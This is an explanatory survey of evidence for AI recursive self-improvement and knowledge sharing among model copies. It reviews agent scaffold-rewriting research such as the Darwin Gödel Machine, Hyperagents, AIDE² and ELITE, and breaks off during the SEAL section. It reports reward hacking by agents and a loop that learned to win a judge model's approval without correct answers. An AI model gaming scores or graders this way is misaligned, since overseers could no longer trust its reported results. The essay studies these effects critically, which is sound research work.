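# Evidence for rapid self-modification and instant knowledge sharing in AI systems

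## What exactly is claimed, and who claims it?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often credit AI systems with two abilities that people lack. One is rapid self-modification, in which a system alters its own program or builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. The other is instant knowledge sharing, in which everything one copy of a system learns is immediately available to every other copy. Both ideas are decades older than today's chatbots. They entered AI companies' public statements in 2026, when leaders and researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warned about how fast their systems were developing. The worry is usually called recursive self-improvement. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) gives Anthropic's definition of it as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously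 designing and developing its own successor".

Rapid self-modification and instant knowledge sharing each cover several technical processes, some routine and some unproven. People can easily use evidence for a routine process to support a claim about an unproven one.

### Where a chatbot's knowledge sits

A modern chatbot runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the network a batch of text, compares its output with the desired output, and calculates the gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would bring the two closer. It makes these changes, then repeats the process a great many times with further batches. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights. The company can later train the finished model further on a smaller set of data, which engineers call fine-tuning.

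Suppose a company offers such a chatbot to millions of people by loading the same weights onto many machines and running thousands of copies, called instances, at once. A user tells one instance that a function in a popular programming library was renamed last week. The instance uses the new name for the rest of the conversation because the user's message is in its context, the text available to the model during a task. The weights have not changed, so instances in other conversations keep using the old name. The first instance will also go back to the old name when its conversation ends, unless something saves the text.

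The scaffold could save the new function name. A scaffold is the ordinary code around the model, with its standing instructions (prompts), tools, memory files and the control loop that calls the model repeatedly until a job is done. A model inside a scaffold that lets it act is an agent. If the scaffold writes the name to a file and puts the file into the context next time, the chatbot will seem to have learned. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean critique, makes this point against popular accounts of chatbots that learn in real time. The service stores earlier conversation and attaches it to the next question, while the weights stay fixed until the company trains an upgrade. To get the new name into the weights, the company would have to collect conversations, pick out the ones worth learning from, compute gradients, test the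 result and load the new weights onto its machines.

### Good, Bostrom and Hinton

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the argument for runaway improvement in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage at greater length than most, including Good's proviso that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quoted passage also includes Good's forecast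 that it was more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

The forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on it. The argument leaves open how long a generation would last, which could be a day or a decade, and whether each step would be larger or smaller than the one before. It also starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, whereas current claims start from systems that do part of the work of AI research.

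Good described a machine that designs another machine. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) traces the later phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2008 blog post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described giving an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". In his version, the program modifies itself. The version AI companies describe in 2026 is closer to Good's. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes version one of a model producing version two, which produces version three, with the improvements growing each round. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement.

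The phrase now has a much broader meaning. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, complains that people apply it to anything from AI that makes human researchers more productive upwards. Ball (2026), an OpenAI employee, separates "weak" from "strong" recursion in *Iron Makes Iron* and notes that the field has long used AI to improve AI. Those making the claims also have a financial interest in them, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it issued its warnings. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports doubts from Matthew Barnett, co-founder of MechanizeWork, who named data and computing power as bottlenecks, and from Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who said Anthropic's account contained some marketing along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

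The older source for knowledge sharing is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists ten advantages he expected digital minds to have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list, and three entries are relevant here. Editability means that it is easier to try out changes in software than in nerve tissue. Bostrom's example is an experimenter who adds neurons to one region of a simulated brain to see what happens, so the entry does not by itself describe self-modification. Duplicability means that software can quickly fill the available hardware with exact copies, whereas a human child starts with none of what its parents learned. Under memory sharing, Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that every copy has whatever any copy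 learned "during the previous hour".

Popular versions tend to leave out his condition that direct transfer of memories needs a standard format, so it would not work between just any two machine intelligences. He also wrote specifically of "databases". A chatbot's memory file is a database in the ordinary sense, and two instances can swap such files today. But what a neural network has learned in its weights is not laid out as a list of entries that could be copied individually.

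Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, starts from the premise that digital computers can run exactly the same computation on physically different hardware, as stated in the notice for his May 2023 lecture, CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he argues that thousands of identical digital agents can therefore look at thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned "by averaging their weight changes". A brain cannot do this because its knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own tissue, so a pupil has to imitate the teacher's output, a process Hinton calls slow and painful. In the abstract for University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he called digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In an interview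 transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies with a trillion connections each would exchange about a trillion bits.

This claim combines two statements. The first is that chatbots know so much because many copies read different text during training and pooled the results. The second is about copies already in use, which OhmyNews quotes Hinton as saying "can share what they know instantly", as if ten thousand people all automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned. The thousands of instances in the example above do not each pick up the new function name from one user's remark, since their weights do not change while they talk, but a listener will imagine that they do.

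### Three versions of self-modification

An agent can rewrite its scaffold. The chatbot in the example might add a line to its own instructions that tells it to look up function names before using them, or replace the code that decides when a job is finished. The model stays the same, so any gain comes from using it better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because anyone, including the agent, can read and edit the code.

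A model can also change its own weights, usually by generating its own training data. It writes problems and attempts answers, a check selects the good attempts, and an ordinary training program computes gradients from them. The changes last after the conversation ends, and they can go wrong in ways that an edited instruction cannot, since teaching the model one thing may damage something else it has learned.

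In the remaining version, AI helps to build its successor, so the improved model is a different model from the one that did the work. Agents write training code, run experiments and produce data. The company then trains a new model, which takes over the agents' work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the complete form, with no people involved, as a future possibility. Chen and colleagues summarise the essay's scale, which runs from people writing all the code, through chatbots, coding agents and agents that delegate to other agents, to agents that design and train the next model.

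Their survey, of July 2026, offers a way to place any particular system. Chen and colleagues gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them along two axes. The first axis is what the system improves:

| What improves | Papers | Corresponding version |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use: outputs, scaffold, or weights adjusted on the spot | 393 | Scaffold rewriting, and some weight changes |
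| The weights, through a separate training phase | 340 | Weight changes |
| The evaluator, meaning whatever decides what counts as "better" | 318 | None alone; all three depend on it |
| AI research itself | 139 | Building a successor |

The last 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how far people are removed from the process. At the lowest level, a person reviews each change. At the middle level, an automatic check, such as a test suite, evaluates the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. At the highest level, a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review.

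Nearly all of the papers take the middle position. They study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. There are very few examples of open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that if each AI builds a better successor, somebody must define "better". Letting the AI define it too, he said, could make the process hard to start and later generations quite unlike the first.

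The counts show where academic effort goes, but they are weak evidence about the most advanced systems. They include work inside the leading companies only when those companies choose to publish it. Three quarters of the papers date from 2026, so there has been time to challenge only a few of them. The papers were sorted mostly by keyword rules, and one person corrected the results.

### Three versions of knowledge sharing

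Copying a finished model is the simplest way to share knowledge between AI systems. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, can transfer that in under three minutes. The new instance has everything that training put into the weights but nothing from other instances' contexts, so it does not have the new function name.

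Copies can also combine in their weights what each has learned separately. This is routine within a training run. Many processors hold the same weights, each computes a gradient from its own slice of the data, and all of them apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. Hinton's account of why chatbots know so much describes this process well. However, averaging gradients within one run is little evidence about whether copies that have already learned different things and diverged can combine that knowledge afterwards.

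Lastly, one instance can pass on text, memories or training data. If the company gives all its instances a shared memory file, one instance can write a note about the renamed function and the others can read it within seconds. A model can also write thousands of worked examples that engineers use to train another model, a method called distillation. The second model learns from the first model's output, as Hinton's pupil learns from a teacher, but it can get through far more material than a pupil can.

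"Rapid" and "instant" therefore cover anything from seconds to months. The times below are rough orders of magnitude for a single step.

| Version | Time for one step | Uncontested | In dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the scaffold | Seconds to edit; hours or days to test the edit | Agents can edit their own code | Whether gains continue and carry over to new tasks |
| Changing the weights | Seconds for one update; hours to weeks for a training run | Models can learn from data they produced | Whether this works without an outside check or loss of older skills |
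| Building a successor | Months | AI does part of the work | How much time it saves, and whether the savings compound |
| Copying a finished model | Minutes | That the copy has the same weights | Very little |
| Combining what copies learned in their weights | Seconds inside a training run; an hour in Bostrom's picture | Copies that train together can average their gradients | Whether copies that learned apart can do so |
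| Passing text, memories or data | Seconds for a note; days or weeks for distillation | Instances can read one another's notes | How much of a skill gets across |

The speed of self-modification should be measured by how long it takes to produce a tested improvement. An agent can change its instructions every few seconds, but nobody can tell whether a change helped until the agent has run the new version on a fair set of tasks. Claims about a "fast takeoff" are instead about how long a whole chain of successors would take to reach superintelligence. Naam reports versions of the theory in which this happens within a year, within months or even within days.

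### The "self" in self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Eryk Salvaggio raises a more basic objection by asking what exactly the "self" is. He quotes the survey by Chen and colleagues, which says that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". On his reading, what looks like a system improving itself is an automatic check that stands in for a person on a particular task. Something has to produce that signal and something has to change it, and whether those parts belong to the system depends on where one draws its boundary.

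The objection is weak for an agent that edits its own scaffold, because the boundary is fairly clear, but much stronger for a company. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code it published in May 2026, but people there still run the research, and the money and chips come from elsewhere. If the next Claude is better, one could say that Claude improved itself, that the staff improved Claude with Claude's help, or that a firm with a growing budget made a better product.

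Acceleration can still be measured, however the "self" is defined. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, write that they are interested in recursive self-improvement because they want to forecast whether the growth of AI capabilities will speed up (METR, 2026). Test scores and dates are enough to measure this, without a theory of where a system's boundaries lie. METR has since measured acceleration inside Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the pace roughly doubled.

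The reply shows that progress is getting faster if the tests are good, but Salvaggio doubts the tests too, because they tend to favour problems that a computer can mark right or wrong. The reply gives less support to the claim about self-improvement. Working out how much of the speed-up comes from AI means separating the models' contribution from that of the staff, the money and the chips, which brings back part of the boundary problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded this difficulty, saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

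*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) offers a way to avoid the word. It treats the loop, rather than the model, as the unit of progress, and asks how easily one can close a new loop in a field that has none. Across the twenty-two fields it covers, whether a field got a loop depended more on whether a machine could check the results than on how good models already were at the work. The paper presents this as a position that goes beyond its measurements, and acknowledges that the way it placed the fields could have produced part of the pattern. Still, its approach turns Salvaggio's question into one that can be answered case by case: what is inside this loop, and what does the checking? For scaffold rewriting, the answer may be one agent and a set of test tasks, while for successor building it currently includes a company's budget, its chips and the people who decide what to run on them.

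## Can AI agents improve themselves by rewriting their own code?

Since 2023, several research groups have shown that an agent can greatly increase its test score by rewriting its own scaffold. Some of the gains hold on tasks that weren't used in the search for better scaffolds. Few researchers have tested whether the rewritten agent is also better at making the next improvement.

Most of these systems run the same loop:

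1. An agent reads its own code, often with logs of tasks it failed, and proposes a change, such as a more precise tool for editing files.
2. It writes the change into a copy of its code.
3. A test program runs the changed copy on a set of tasks and scores it.
4. A selection rule uses the score to keep or discard the copy.
5. The loop starts again from an agent that it has kept.

In the last step, either the kept agent writes the next change to its own code, or a separate agent that never changes continues to edit that code. An agent can speed up its own improvement only in the first case.

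### From proof to trial and error

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter loop in 2003. The machine he described in *Goedel Machines* rewrites itself only after it has proved that the change is useful. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) explains how this works. The machine's initial software contains axioms that describe its hardware, the software itself and whatever is known about its surroundings, along with a utility function that defines what counts as better. A proof searcher works systematically through pairs of programs and proofs until it finds a proof that switching to the new program will increase utility.

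Schmidhuber showed that such a machine can be designed so that every rewrite is globally optimal by the machine's utility function, even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher. The guarantee is subject to the limits that the logician Kurt Gödel found on what a formal system can prove, and the machine would never make a useful change without first proving that it was useful.

Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a scaffold around a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests. The effect of even this seemingly useful tool on a coding agent depends on the task and how the model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse an agent in another. Current systems therefore make the change and measure what happens. This is far easier than writing a proof, but it gives only a noisy score on a limited set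 of tasks, and most objections to the published results stem from that limitation.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zelikman and colleagues built an early version of the loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). They began with a seed improver, a short program that takes a solution to a task and a function for scoring solutions, then asks a language model for a better solution. An improver is also a program, so they could run it on its own code. In their notation, I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L), where I<sub>t</sub> is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and û scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks. They reasoned that a program good at improving other solutions may also be good at improving itself.

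*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026), an audit of the field, reports that the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the idea to a complete coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each iteration picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent read the logs of its test runs, proposed one new feature and added it to its code. The resulting agent attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code, and the most promising agents attempted 200 in total.

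The archive keeps every agent that still works, including mediocre ones. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. This lets the search return to a design that looked poor at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a widely used set of repairs to real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. One such run took about two weeks and incurred what the paper describes as "significant API costs", the fees for using the model. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The gain was smaller on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some shrinkage is expected when a search picks whichever agent did best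 on a small set of tasks.

The changes were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view files by line, to replace a piece of text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some of the improvement carried over to tasks the search had never used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

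A loop like this favours any change that raises the score, whether or not the agent gets better at the work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warned that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated rounds could amplify the problem. A later rerun suggests that the gains can be narrow. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap 2026 model. On the 60 tasks used to guide the search, taken from the harder SWE-bench Pro, the average score rose from 60.0% to 86.7%. On two benchmarks not used in the search, the average fell slightly, from 64.0% to 63.3% on one and from 64.0% to 62.7% on the other.

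Ren and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their starting agent was much stronger, which may have left fewer general flaws to fix. Even so, the 2025 evidence of transfer does not show that the method generally produces improvements that transfer. The price has also fallen a lot. A run in the rerun cost about $45 and took about 43 hours.

### Is the best agent also the best parent?

The Darwin Gödel Machine explicitly assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding tests should also be better at rewriting itself, because rewriting one's own code is a coding task. This is plausible, but an agent can score well through a narrow trick that gives its descendants nothing to build on, while a lower-scoring agent with cleaner code may be easier to improve.

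Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) to address this problem. It rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the method. For each clade, the system counts how many test tasks its members passed and failed, and turns the counts into a range of plausible success rates. It then draws one rate at random from each range and expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so the system still expands it occasionally.

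Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew every agent's true clade score could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But the true score depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the working system has to estimate it from those it has already produced.

In the reruns by Ren and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 88.3% on the 60 tasks and the Darwin version scored 86.7%, a difference of one task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used almost the same number of task evaluations but finished sooner, in about 16 hours, so its advantage was mostly speed.

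*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) challenged the assumption in a different way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve next, and the agent cannot edit that procedure. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. This matters most outside coding, where skill at the task may have little to do with skill at rewriting software.

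The researchers tested the hyperagents on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and on writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. On held-out tests, median accuracy on papers across five runs rose from 0 to 0.710, and the robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The starting agent scored 0 on papers because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. When the researchers kept the meta agent fixed, the scores reached only 0 and 0.213. When they adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure to each field by hand, it reached 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents scored higher without that manual work, but the difference was not statistically significant.

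Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also directly measured how well the agents could make improvements. They took agents that had evolved on papers and robots and moved them to a new field, grading mathematics solutions. Each meta agent then produced new task agents for 50 iterations without being changed itself. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones made substantial gains.

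Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not consider this a clean comparison because the task agent moved to the new field along with the meta agent, so the evolved improvers also started with different task agents. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* reports a further experiment that separates the two and attributes nearly all of the benefit to the meta agent. If that result holds up, it is some of the better evidence that an improver can learn something general. The paper states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

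### Eight days with a research agent

The most carefully designed test of a single system came in September 2026. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, worked on AIDE, an agent that improves a piece of code against a measurable target, for instance by training a more accurate model. All five authors work for Weco AI, the company that makes AIDE. They set themselves four criteria:

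- the same run must find several improvements, since one could be luck;
- every version must work within the same budget, so that a gain cannot come from spending more;
- the gains must carry over to tasks that the selection never used;
- the comparison must include a strong agent built by people.

The AIDE² system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold engineering until it has spent a fixed sum on model use and running its code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop chooses which rewrites to keep by a private score, based on data the research agent never sees. About a quarter of the rewrites that failed on the private score had beaten the current best on the public score, so selecting on the public score would have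 accepted them.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The held-out results, with one standard error, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
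|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on every test. Its lead over the human-built agent was large on programming contests and weather forecasting, small on MLE-Bench, and within the noise on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from a single task run three times, but it is still striking because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting.

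Part of the gain came from shorter prompts. The starting agent put the full history of earlier attempts into each prompt, while the final agent used a short summary, which made prompts up to about fifty times smaller. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent could make more attempts within its spending limit. The final agent also spread its effort over five strategies instead of always refining the best attempt so far. Inspection showed that one of its additions, a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, had never changed a decision.

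Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked the agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, then put the resulting programs into real training code. A result counted as reward hacking if the program crashed there or kept less than half of its measured speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The test covered only 38 cases, so the difference between the final agent and the human-built one is about three cases. The fall is encouraging because the agents were never selected for avoiding reward hacking, but the researchers could not tell which rewrite caused it.

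The word "recursive" in the title needs a qualification. Weco's human-built agent rewrote the research agent throughout the eight-day run. The research agent got better, but it did not rewrite itself.

The paper tested this with an "ignition test", which compared an evolved agent with the human-built agent in charge of the outer loop. Both started from the same research agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the paper calls the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and says a larger test would cost too much.

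### Choosing changes without test scores

Running every candidate on test tasks takes up most of the time in these systems and encourages adaptation to the test. In November 2026, Ren, Schmidhuber and colleagues asked whether an agent could choose its changes without running those tasks. Their method, ELITE, reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent and discards versions that fail basic checks, such as whether the code compiles. A language model then reads the remaining versions, identifies which changes complement or contradict one another, and combines a compatible selection in one new agent. If this agent passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the parent. No candidate attempts a test task until the process is over.

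With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the score on the 60 tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, which had used the same tasks to guide their search, scored slightly higher. On the two other benchmarks, ELITE outscored both machines, reaching 73.3% and 69.3%, up from 64.0% on each. A run took about five hours and cost about $8.

In one variant, the researchers tested the seven versions on 30 of the tasks and kept the best. The score on the 60 tasks rose to 91.7%, but the scores on the other benchmarks were lower than ELITE's. This comparison rests on a single run of the variant, but it fits the suspicion that some of the gains from selecting by test score come from adapting to the test.

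The "evaluation-free" method still relies on basic checks of the code. Without them, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. The method also cannot detect when a change has made the agent worse. In one run examined afterwards, five of ten rounds produced an accepted agent, and the score fell twice. The first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the later changes together added five points.

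The need for a reliable check is also the main reason some researchers doubt that these loops will run unaided. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, told Schlak (2026) in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that verification is the real gap, because a system that cannot tell good results from bad may stall after its first round. He added that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents*, told Schlak that the remaining obstacles have known solutions that need refining. He put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. A start-up he co-founded to build one had raised more than $650 million.

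### A better product or a better improver

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how well papers in this field support their claims. They searched for papers on the preprint server arXiv that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173. Of these, 114 described a working loop with an experiment, and 90 called their own system recursively self-improving. The auditors graded the 90 by the kinds of test they reported, whatever the outcome:

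| Grade | What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A demonstration without measurements | 2 |
| E1 | A gain only on the tasks used in development | 7 |
| E2 | A test of the final system on at least partly separate tasks | 36 |
| E3 | E2, plus such tests at several points in the run or on repeated runs | 32 |
| E4 | E3, plus some comparison of improvers on equal budgets | 13 |

Even E4 does not guarantee a test of the recursion, because several kinds of comparison qualify. Of the 90 papers, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of those reported some related comparison, nearly always in favour of the new system. Only four ran an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on the same budget, which isolates the improver's effect. One was *Self-Taught Optimizer*, whose result was mixed. In another, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to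 a copy of a system, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy.

The auditors' figures also have weaknesses, because an AI assistant did the first round of grading. When a person independently graded a random sample of 30 papers, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements with the AI. The AI's errors tended to favor the papers. In the full set, 60% appeared to test the final system on tasks not used for selection, compared with 45% in the human-checked sample. However, a separate person graded all the improver comparisons without seeing the first results, so the count of four is more reliable than most of the other figures.

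A high final score can mislead about the improver in three ways, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng set out mathematically. The simplest is luck. Suppose none of the N proposed changes has any effect and the scores differ only by random noise. The loop accepts a change whenever it sets a new record. The second score in a series beats the first with probability 1/2, the third is the highest so far with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

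1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

For 99 proposals, the formula gives 4.2 accepted changes, and the reported gain would average about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, even if nothing had improved. The formula is only a rough guide, since real scores are not independent. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposals in its main run, and two and four in the others, so the number of accepted changes is weak evidence by itself. The held-out results do show that the AIDE² agent really improved.

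Bias in the grader can also produce a false gain. If the same kind of AI model judges the work during the search and in the final test, the system can learn to produce work that model approves, even when the work is wrong. In one experiment the auditors describe, a judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

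The remaining problem would persist even with perfect measurements. The agent and its improver change together during a run, so each improver works only on the agent that exists at that moment. If gains grow, the improver may have become better, or the agent may have reached a stage where improvement is easier. If gains shrink, the improver may have become worse, or it may still be getting better while the agent approaches the limit of what the tests can measure. ELITE's large first gain and small later ones are consistent with either explanation. The auditors give an example of two agents that both score zero, where any improver would add 0.1 to one and 0.8 to the other. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver on the second, the later one looks eight times better, although the two are equally good. More runs of the same kind cannot resolve this.

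*Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents* compare runs in which the improver can change with runs in which it stays fixed. Runs went better when the improver could change. But the two kinds of run soon work on different agents, so the comparison cannot show that a late improver would beat an early one on the same agent.

A company that wants a better coding agent can benefit even if the improver stays the same. A fixed improver can produce useful gains for a long time, as a team of engineers does. But the claim that self-improvement will accelerate depends on the improver getting better too, because a fixed one gives no reason to expect each round to make the next one easier.

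### What fixed weights allow and prevent

STOP, the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, Hyperagents, AIDE² and ELITE all leave the underlying model's weights unchanged. This makes their results easier to interpret, because a higher score cannot come from a newer model.

Better scaffolds can improve an agent's performance a great deal. Srikanth and colleagues tested their starting and final agents with several different models and a larger budget. On the programming contests, the final agent scored 1858 with the cheap Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1796 with the far more expensive Claude Fable 5. The comparison somewhat favors the final agent, because 48 of the starting agent's contest runs ended early when their prompts grew too long for the model. A scaffold developed with one model can also help a later one. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved their evolved agent from Claude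 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

Fixed weights also limit how much the loop can improve an agent. The same model usually proposes, writes and uses the changes, so a flaw in its reasoning affects every stage, as STOP's failure with weaker models suggests. Many of the large gains also came from improving deliberately simple scaffolds, which had much to fix. When Ren and colleagues started with an established agent running on the powerful Claude Opus 5.5, the score on the 60 tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, less than half the gain they had seen with the simpler scaffold and the cheaper model. On machine learning competitions, Srikanth and colleagues found no clear benefit from their evolved scaffold when it ran on Claude Fable 5.

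Once a scaffold lets a model use most of what it has learned, rewriting the scaffold further adds little. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledged that the underlying model limits their system, and suggested that a future version might also update the model by rewriting its own training script.

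## Can a model improve itself by changing its own weights?

A model can improve by training on material it has written itself, as several groups have demonstrated since 2025. The published gains come mostly from small models, depend on some check of the results, and often shrink after two or three rounds. In some experiments, the model writes its own study material from new information, which mainly adds knowledge. In others, it practises on problems it has set itself, which mainly adds skill.

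### How SEAL writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL, a system that turns new text into training data. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading them. SEAL has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit". For factual material, this is a list of statements that follow from the passage. If the passage reported that a programming library had renamed a function, the self-edit might state that code using the old name will fail. An ordinary training program then fine-tunes the model on these statements. In the paper's notation, this step is θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE), where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after training, SE is the self-edit, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given text. To reduce computation,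 the program leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, a method called LoRA.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. After each update, the changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. SEAL tries each one three times, keeps the best for each passage, and trains the model to write more like those. It therefore trains the model's ability to produce updates, which most experiments with scaffolds don't test.

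The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its prompt.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
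| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's statements, after two rounds | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. After two rounds, the small model wrote study material for itself that worked at least as well as GPT-4.1's.

However, a better instruction could have produced much of this gain. The untrained model reached 49.4% accuracy, above SEAL's headline figure, when asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing what followed from it. The outer loop then raised that to 55.6%. Across the five instructions tested, the outer loop added about 3 to 11 points.

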